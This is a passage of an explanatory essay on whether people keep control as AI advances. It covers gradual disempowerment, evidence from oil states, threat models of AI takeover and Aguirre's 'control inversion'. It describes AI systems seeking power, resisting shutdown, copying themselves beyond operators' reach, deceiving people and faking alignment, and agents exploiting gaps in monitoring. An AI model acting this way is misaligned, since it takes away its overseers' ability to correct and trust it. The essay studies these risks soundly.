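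Where the measures are binding, residents now have control over whether a large data centre goes up near them, but not over what companies train elsewhere. If forty towns turn a company away, it can still build in one that accepts it, just as one developer out of ten is enough to build a dangerous system. Bans on new construction also don't close the more than 200 data centres already operating in Ohio.

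Local opposition can still make expansion slower and more expensive. Levy (2026) wrote in August, in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, that this opposition had disrupted the plans of the world's richest companies and that President Trump had come to the industry's defence. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. But even a statewide ban would leave companies free to build in other states and to train whatever they liked in their existing data centres.

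## Control that people hold because they are needed

People get most of what they want from companies and governments without voting on it. Bakeries open early because customers pay for fresh bread, and governments build schools partly because they need engineers and literate soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they couldn't run without them. If AI could replace people in almost every role, that reason would disappear, even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its owner asked.

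People can influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people has more influence, but is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They claim only that existing societies give people much of what they want, not that those societies are just.

### What economies, cultures and states need people for

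Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she usually has money because somebody needs her work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people still did the rest. Someone using a calculator has to know which sum to do, but AI could work that out as well as do the arithmetic.

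Competition would push firms to hand decisions to AI. Students may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which gives employers another reason to buy machines. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

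The change could begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are cheaper but their work reflects human values less well, those values could lose influence even if machines don't replace anyone.

Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have only a handful. This limit is loose, since many harmful ideas have lasted for centuries. AI could remove it by producing, passing on and even consuming culture. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's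 Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring it out in another company's model.

States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and these people can refuse orders. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused. A government with automated police and soldiers wouldn't face such refusals. AI could also draft and interpret laws, perhaps making them too complex for citizens to follow without its help.

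### How loss in one domain speeds loss in the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of the three domains to protect another only shifts the burden. If wages collapse, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it, which would give the state power over them and leave them with less power over the state. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that automation is good, as tobacco companies once did for cigarettes.

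*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could replace lost wages, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI for revenue, which is part of the problem it is meant to solve. It may still be the best option, because a state whose economy runs on AI would have little else to tax.

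In a discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, its author asked why the three domains wouldn't reinforce one another in a good direction, since they start out serving people fairly well. The links between the domains can work either way, so their existence alone doesn't mean things will get worse. The argument also needs a separate pressure to replace people in each domain, which Kulveit and colleagues think comes from competition.

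### A general strike in two states

Suppose a state collects and spends $10 billion a month, and 70% of its revenue comes from taxes on labour. Its workers call a general strike to demand a one-time pension payment that would cost the state $5 billion. The workers have enough savings to last three months, and the state has $14 billion in reserve. Now suppose AI has taken over most of the work, and only 10% of the same revenue comes from taxes on labour.

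| | 70% of revenue from labour | 10% of revenue from labour |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost per month of strike | $7 billion | $1 billion |
| How long the reserve lasts | 2 months | 14 months |
| Cost of a three-month strike | $21 billion | $3 billion |
| Cheaper for the state | Paying the $5 billion | Waiting for the strikers to run out of money |

The table includes only lost taxes on labour. Where labour provides 70% of revenue, the damage would be greater than the table shows, because idle factories make no taxable profit and hospitals would have to turn patients away. Where it provides 10%, machines would keep most of the factories and hospitals running.

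Even the more powerful strike gives workers influence rather than control. They can make it hard for the government to refuse their demands, but they can't decide how it responds. It might pay for the pensions by closing libraries, or it might send in the army.

People can benefit from being needed without having any influence. A government that builds schools because its army needs literate recruits would build them whether or not parents asked, so those parents don't control the school system. Being needed does give people some control on a smaller scale. For example, a nurse whom several hospitals want to hire can largely choose where she works.

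Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowered people as unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They therefore fear mostly that people will lose influence, along with the control over their own lives that many get from having money and useful skills.

### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already need their citizens' taxes less because they live on other income, such as oil revenue. Political scientists call these rentier states. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such states should be less accountable to their people.

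Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals were too, but exports of other commodities weren't. One explanation he tested is that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say.

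Haber and Menaldo (2009) objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors struck oil in 1938, so comparing it with Denmark may lead us to attribute to oil a system of government that predates it. They instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil liberties.

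Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change*. They conclude that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments in developing countries captured it in the 1970s. This fits the theory well, because oil should free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But Andersen and Ross proposed the dividing line after seeing that the longer record showed no effect, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

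The effect also varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that the political scientist Thad Dunning found oil-rich countries in Latin America to be more democratic, on average, than their neighbours. In a review of the research, Ross (2013) says there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. This is a narrower claim than saying that oil destroys democracies, and Norway is still a democracy after more than fifty years of oil production.

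The evidence gives some support to the fear that dictators who don't need their people will be harder to remove. We can learn less from it about whether established democracies would decay. Oil states are also a milder case than AI could create, because they still need police officers, soldiers and officials, and AI might replace those too.

### Slaves and serfs were needed too

Slaves and serfs had hardly any say, even though rulers and landowners needed them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies did abhorrent things, but argue that because those societies still relied on people, people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

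People who are needed as a group can still be treated terribly as individuals. On Caribbean sugar plantations in the 18th century, so many enslaved people died that owners kept buying replacements from Africa. The owners needed labour, but they could replace any particular labourer. Being needed protects people better when they are hard to replace and able to withhold their work. After the Black Death killed perhaps half of England's population, wages rose despite a law meant to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. But in much of eastern Europe, where workers were also scarce, landlords later used their political power to tie peasants more firmly to the land.

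The objection therefore shows that being needed doesn't guarantee people a say. People could still be worse off if nobody needed them, though, since even the plantation owners had to keep a workforce alive.

### Whether votes and laws would be enough

Votes and legal rights might also protect people after their work has lost its value. Pensioners pay little tax on labour and rarely serve in the army, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. This is good evidence that people can keep influence without being economically useful. But workers also have reasons to defend pensions, because many have retired parents and most expect to be old one day. It is less clear who would defend everyone's pension if nobody worked.

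Duvenaud expects politics to become more bitter in such a society. If people can raise their income only by persuading the government to give their group more, he thinks many will become full-time activists, and governments will be tempted to restrict protest. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that could organise effective opposition. In his view, Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries mainly because freedom and private property made those states grow. If that is the whole explanation, rights will lose their main support when people stop contributing to growth. But courts, parties and voters who have grown used to having rights can also defend them.

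In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the broader criticism that the scenario is too deterministic, because it includes the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but neglects the feedback that would slow it down. People threatened by machines have often fought back, as the Luddites did in 1811 and American screenwriters did in 2023. The recent votes against data centres are a similar reaction. Institutions also differ, so the European Union might absorb the shock better than the United States.

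His examples also show that people can protect their influence more easily while they can still strike. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months, because the studios still needed their scripts. The Luddites broke machines, but the government sent thousands of soldiers against them.

### Whether the owners would stay in control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages vanished, it argues, profits would go to the humans who own AI companies and other capital, and AI could invest the money for them. Presidents and chief executives would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and would be few enough to make a deal with one another. It therefore predicts an extreme concentration of power unless AI is misaligned. It guesses, without much data, that a future in which every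 human ends up disempowered even though AI is aligned is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. Mowshowitz, also without much data, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, even if AI systems do what their users want.

Some of the paper's authors replied in the comments that formal power can outlast real power. English kings once had a large say in how their officials collected customs duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how to spend them. Owners of AI could likewise end up holding legal title to an economy they neither understand nor direct. Their property would also depend on the state's willingness to protect it.

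Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power gently. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in 1688. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The example is also weak because the power kings lost went to other people. It shows that owners can lose control, but not that nobody would have it.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, asks whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about the paper, he points out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. But impoverished aristocrats could take jobs in the new economy, while people whom AI had made unnecessary could not. Those people would also include some who never had any privileges to lose.

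If the critique is right about the owners, the only dispute is whether a few people would keep control or nobody would. Either way, most people would lose the influence they have because they are needed.

### A baseline that doesn't require steering

This baseline holds even if humanity never controlled its future. Garfinkel may be right that nobody chose farming or the modern world, but rulers still needed farmers' grain, and modern governments still need taxes. Duvenaud says that people's control over their states is already very weak. He and his co-authors expect people to lose the influence that comes from being needed, which people have had without choosing society's direction.

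The baseline is also easier to check than most, because researchers can track labour's share of income, the sources of a government's revenue and the number of people in its security forces. Influence itself is harder to measure. In highlights from the same interview, Duvenaud calls claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" very vague, and describes plans for an index of gradual disempowerment to make them more precise. He still puts the chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, a figure that includes disasters faster than gradual disempowerment.

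People also differ in how much of this control they have now. A surgeon has more to lose than a man no employer has wanted for years, and a Norwegian taxpayer has more to lose than a citizen of a state that already funds itself from oil.

The loss would be more serious if people couldn't reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. A government that relies on oil revenue may need its taxpayers again when oil prices collapse. A government that relied on AI wouldn't lose it in the same way, so people would have to regain their influence through votes, laws or property, if those still worked.

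## AI as an agent that could hold control itself

Gradual disempowerment could end with nobody in control, but an older fear is that the machines themselves would take over. Nyholm quotes Alan Turing's remark of 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing thought such machines were remote but "not astronomically remote", according to *Mocking AI Panic*, and expected them within a thousand years if they came at all. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself put anyone in charge, and Turing said little about how it would do so for machines, except that they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

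In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected a common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers didn't put in, and that they can therefore always interfere with it. He pointed to programs that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had programmed them. He also worried that people might act too late for their control to help. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if his brakes work, and the owner of an automated bottle factory might go bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such people to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel what position they are in. He warned that if people start a machine with which they "cannot efficiently interfere", they had better be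 sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

The car and the bottle factory don't resist their owners. Wiener comes closer to describing a machine that would when he compares machines to slaves. Slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave has wishes of his own from the start, and the comparison doesn't explain why a machine would have any.

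### Why an opponent is harder to control than nature

A more recent argument is meant to fill this gap. Some AI systems will probably act in pursuit of a goal, either because their designers want this or because training happens to produce it. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues its goal well may seek them. It may also try to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, just as a chess program protects its king without fearing death. The philosopher Adam Bales outlines this reasoning in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and takes it seriously, though he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

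If the argument is right, AI differs from earlier technologies because it could choose its actions to defeat people trying to correct it. Earlier technologies failed, spread and had effects nobody foresaw, but none of them chose its actions this way.

Ashby's law, that a regulator needs enough responses to match the disturbances it faces, helps explain why it matters whether an AI is an agent. Suppose a regulator can handle 11 of 12 possible disturbances. If all 12 are equally likely, it succeeds about 92% of the time. An opponent who knows about the gap will choose the twelfth every time, and the regulator will always fail.

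| Disturbances the regulator can answer | Success when nature picks at random | Success when an opponent knows the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 50% | 0% |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | 0% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 100% |

Fixing any weakness in a bridge makes it safer against the weather, but against a fully informed opponent only fixing the last weakness helps, because the opponent can exploit any that remain.

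An opponent can also hide what it is doing. In Ashby's table with three rows, each row is a disturbance that needs a different response. If nature picks row 1 in 80% of cases, a regulator that can't see the row can always give the response to row 1 and succeed 80% of the time. An opponent would notice the habit and stop picking row 1. The regulator could then guarantee only a one-in-three chance of success, by responding at random. Finally, a flood may disable the pumps by accident, but an opponent can take responses away deliberately, for example by copying itself to a computer that its operators can't switch off.

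Real opponents don't know every gap, and defenders can put some things out of reach. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even an AI that had manipulated people into granting it control would still have to get through institutional and technical chokepoints. In its simulation, these slowed the most intelligent agents disproportionately, because agents can wait for permission while they search for a solution, and the most intelligent ones search only briefly. For example, if a permit takes 30 days, an agent that needs 100 days of searching can apply at the start and lose no time, while one that needs a single day has to wait another 29. Its advantage falls from a hundredfold to about threefold. This is a good reason to keep chokepoints, but the delay gives a company racing its rivals an equally good reason to remove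 them.

### Trains, toads, bacteria and mutineers

People have often lost control of things that weren't working against them. In July 2013 an unattended oil train rolled downhill into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed, exploded and killed 47 people. Nobody could undo the damage, but regulators could tighten the rules for parking trains without worrying that a train would try to evade them.

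Living things are harder to stop because they multiply. In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads largely ignored the beetles and spread, and Australia now has an estimated 200 million of them.

Bacteria also adapt to what people do about them. When an antibiotic kills most of an infection, the survivors multiply, and the population evolves resistance without any planning. In this respect bacteria resemble the opponent who always picks the twelfth disturbance. But bacteria can't anticipate a treatment and prepare for it. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that happens to resist one of them will probably die from another.

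Mutineers can plan. In April 1789 Fletcher Christian and his followers on HMS *Bounty* seized Captain Bligh while he slept, so he had no chance to use his authority or weapons, and set him adrift with 18 others.

| Case | Hard to reverse | Makes copies of itself | Adapts to countermeasures | Plans against them | Made by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway train | The damage is | No | No | No | Yes |
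| Cane toads | Yes | Yes | Slowly | No | No |
| Resistant bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mutinous crew | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Typical computer virus | Often | Yes | Only if someone rewrites it | No | Yes |
| The AI system people fear | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these features are not new, even in artefacts. Computer viruses copy themselves, and Wiener's draughts programs adapted to their opponents. Those programs also planned against their programmers, but only within the game, where no move could stop someone from switching them off. An artefact that could plan against its own correction would be new, and the ability to copy itself would make it much harder to deal with than a ship's crew.

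The *Bounty* mutiny also shows that opponents who plan don't always win. The Royal Navy sent a ship after the mutineers and captured 14 of the *Bounty*'s men in Tahiti. People have long controlled other people through pay, law and force. This works partly because people think at about the same speed and can't duplicate themselves, so we can't assume it would work on AI.

### Whether AI's gain would be people's loss

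People would not automatically lose power if AI systems became very powerful. Bales distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* someone, which is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to do things because she becomes rich, and her patients gain some because they recover. The argument that AI will seek power is about power to do things, so it doesn't by itself show that anyone would lose power.

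Bales then describes three ways in which people might lose it:

- **Domination**: AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a team with the players' consent and for their benefit doesn't dominate them.
- **Incapacitation**: AI systems undermine people's ability to build a good life, for instance by making it hard to get food and shelter or to form friendships.
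- **Disenfranchisement**: humanity loses whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement is measured against what people "would otherwise have had" rather than what they had in the past, so Garfinkel's history of farming can't refute the worry. Disenfranchisement also differs from incapacitation, since people could live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction AI systems decided.

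How likely each of these is depends partly on the systems' goals. A system whose goal is to give good advice about one share purchase within the next minute would gain little from controlling the world, whereas almost anything could be useful to a system meant to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method.

Whether an AI would seek power over people also depends on how capable it is. Bales thinks it has most reason to do so if it needs their labour or fears their interference. A weak system couldn't get that power, and an extremely strong one might have little reason to seek it, so capabilities would have to fall in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. But an extremely strong system could still take the land and energy people need, even without seeking power over them.

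Systems in that zone might prefer trade to force, as countries often do, because people could fight back using AI systems they still controlled. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

### Aguirre's "control inversion"

Aguirre is much more pessimistic. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says that people have meaningful control over an AI system if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not have this control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are. He expects AI to absorb power from its users as it becomes more autonomous, rather than give them power as a tool does. On this view, the first company or country to build superintelligence would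 soon lose control of it.

His main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass for her staff. As Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435*, she ends up with very little say even if the staff never rebel, because they want to get on with their work and find well-meaning ways to route decisions around her.

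The analogy shows how people could lose control to AI that meant them no harm, but slowness alone doesn't rule out control. Most shareholders meet only once a year, yet they can still dismiss the directors. They keep control by limiting in advance what directors may do and reserving a few decisions for themselves. However, they also rely on auditors and lawyers who can read a company's accounts about as fast as its managers can write them. People in charge of a superintelligence would have to rely on other AI systems to keep up with it, and would need some reason to trust those systems. Aguirre accepts that people might be able to control a superintelligence if they developed it with extreme care, expanded its abilities gradually and used mathematical proofs to check its behaviour. He thinks this would require the industry to reverse nearly everything it does now.

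Even if humanity has never controlled its future, a control inversion would be new, and it could leave people worse off because an AI would have gained that control. Farmers have never controlled the rain, but they would be much worse off if a neighbour did, because he could charge them for it or keep it all for himself.

### States and corporations as artificial agents

The political theorist David Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, argues that people have already spent centuries building artificial agents with superhuman powers, namely states and corporations. These can outlive their members, carry out plans that no individual could, and work in very different places, which is how he explains the prosperity of both Denmark and South Korea. He calls the change they brought the "First Singularity". States and corporations made people richer and healthier, but they also fought world wars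 and built nuclear weapons, and he writes that if the world ends, they will have caused it.

In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), an interview with the journalist Helen Lewis, Runciman notes that Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton in 1651. He also argues that if killer robots ever destroy humanity, it will be because people lost control of the political and economic machines behind them. These points make the best objection to treating AI as unique. If a state is an artefact that can set goals and defeat people who try to correct it, control has already passed to artefacts. A police state, for example, plans against its opponents about as well as anything in the table above.

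One reply is that states and corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders. Merion West's review of *The Handover* criticizes Runciman for ignoring civil disobedience and protest. One of his own examples supports this criticism. In an interview just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Runciman took the dismissal to show how much a company's internal structure matters. Altman had his job back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

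Refusal is often much harder than that. Smith observes in *Cyborgs Old & New* that bureaucracies restrict the spontaneity of the people in them. A clerk who refuses to stamp a deportation order may lose her job to someone who will. Still, a government that needs thousands of clerks has to consider what most of them will tolerate.

Runciman concedes that states and corporations have always depended to some extent on the people who make them up, and that thinking machines may change this. In the interview he gives one reason states might want that change. Two nuclear powers in a crisis are like drivers in a game of chicken, and each can make its threats more credible by showing that a machine without qualms will launch its weapons. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, points out that companies run by AI could be much faster than human ones and wouldn't need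 to motivate or pay staff in the same way. He thinks the same might apply to armies and governments.

People have survived living with states and corporations, which are powerful artificial agents, but those agents always needed people to act for them. Their history is therefore less reassuring about AI than it may seem. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, the New Yorker's review of Runciman's book, adds that a murderous superintelligence would be "genuinely new", so no amount of history could show that it was safe.

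### Whether people decide what AI does

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, thinks the idea that AI could hold control itself rests on a misunderstanding. In his view, people decide what tasks AI performs, and machines have only the values people give them and come with an on-off switch. To act against its program, a machine would have to be alive, meaning able to preserve and reproduce itself without human help. He considers an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people out of control only in the sense that a runaway train is, and he holds the people who programmed and deployed it responsible.

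Mueller also distinguishes three orders of control. In the first, an animal or a machine regulates itself, as a guided missile does when it homes in on a target. In the second, markets, laws and languages coordinate large numbers of people without any one of them directing the whole. In the third, governments use public policy to try to adjust the results when enough people dislike them. Mueller sees AI as a recent extension of the second order, which he calls human control even though no individual has it. He therefore agrees with Garfinkel that nobody is steering, but doesn't find it alarming.

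He is right about responsibility, and also that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which makes a complete takeover much harder. But an AI system can need people without obeying them, just as kings needed peasants. On Bales's account, needing human labour would give an AI system a reason to want power over people.

His claim that people decide what AI does fits a missile better than it fits the AI agents of late 2026. A person may ask an agent to repair a program, but the agent chooses most of the steps. Chin and colleagues mention agents working on the code of Amazon's cloud service that inadvertently shut parts of it down and disrupted communications around the world, though people could fix the problem. *Control Inversion* cites more worrying cases of AI systems strategically deceiving people, resisting being shut down and pretending to share their trainers'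 aims. AI systems don't have to be alive to do these things. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

Such behaviour is still far from a machine holding control, and the Singapore Consensus found no evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Mueller's objection therefore fairly describes who is in charge today, but it doesn't show that this can't change. The off switch also protects people only if they know when to use it, which was Wiener's point about the bottle factory.

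### Loss without a new controller

People could also lose control because of AI that never holds control itself. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone can be enough, even with AI far below superintelligence. For example, fake evidence made with AI can overwhelm a court, and fake papers can overwhelm a scientific journal. If a journal's editors can check 100 submissions a month and 1,000 arrive, they can no longer reliably publish good work and reject bad work, even though no AI system has taken over the journal.

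In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental problem with superintelligence is the power it would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not a system ever goes rogue. He thinks many people wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. A superintelligence that helped anyone design a virus on request would be perfectly obedient, but nobody would control the result.

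Different kinds of loss call for different defences. If nobody is choosing the fake papers to get past a particular check, every improvement in the journal's screening will catch more of them, just as every repair makes a bridge safer in bad weather. This is no longer true once someone or something studies the screening and writes papers to defeat it.
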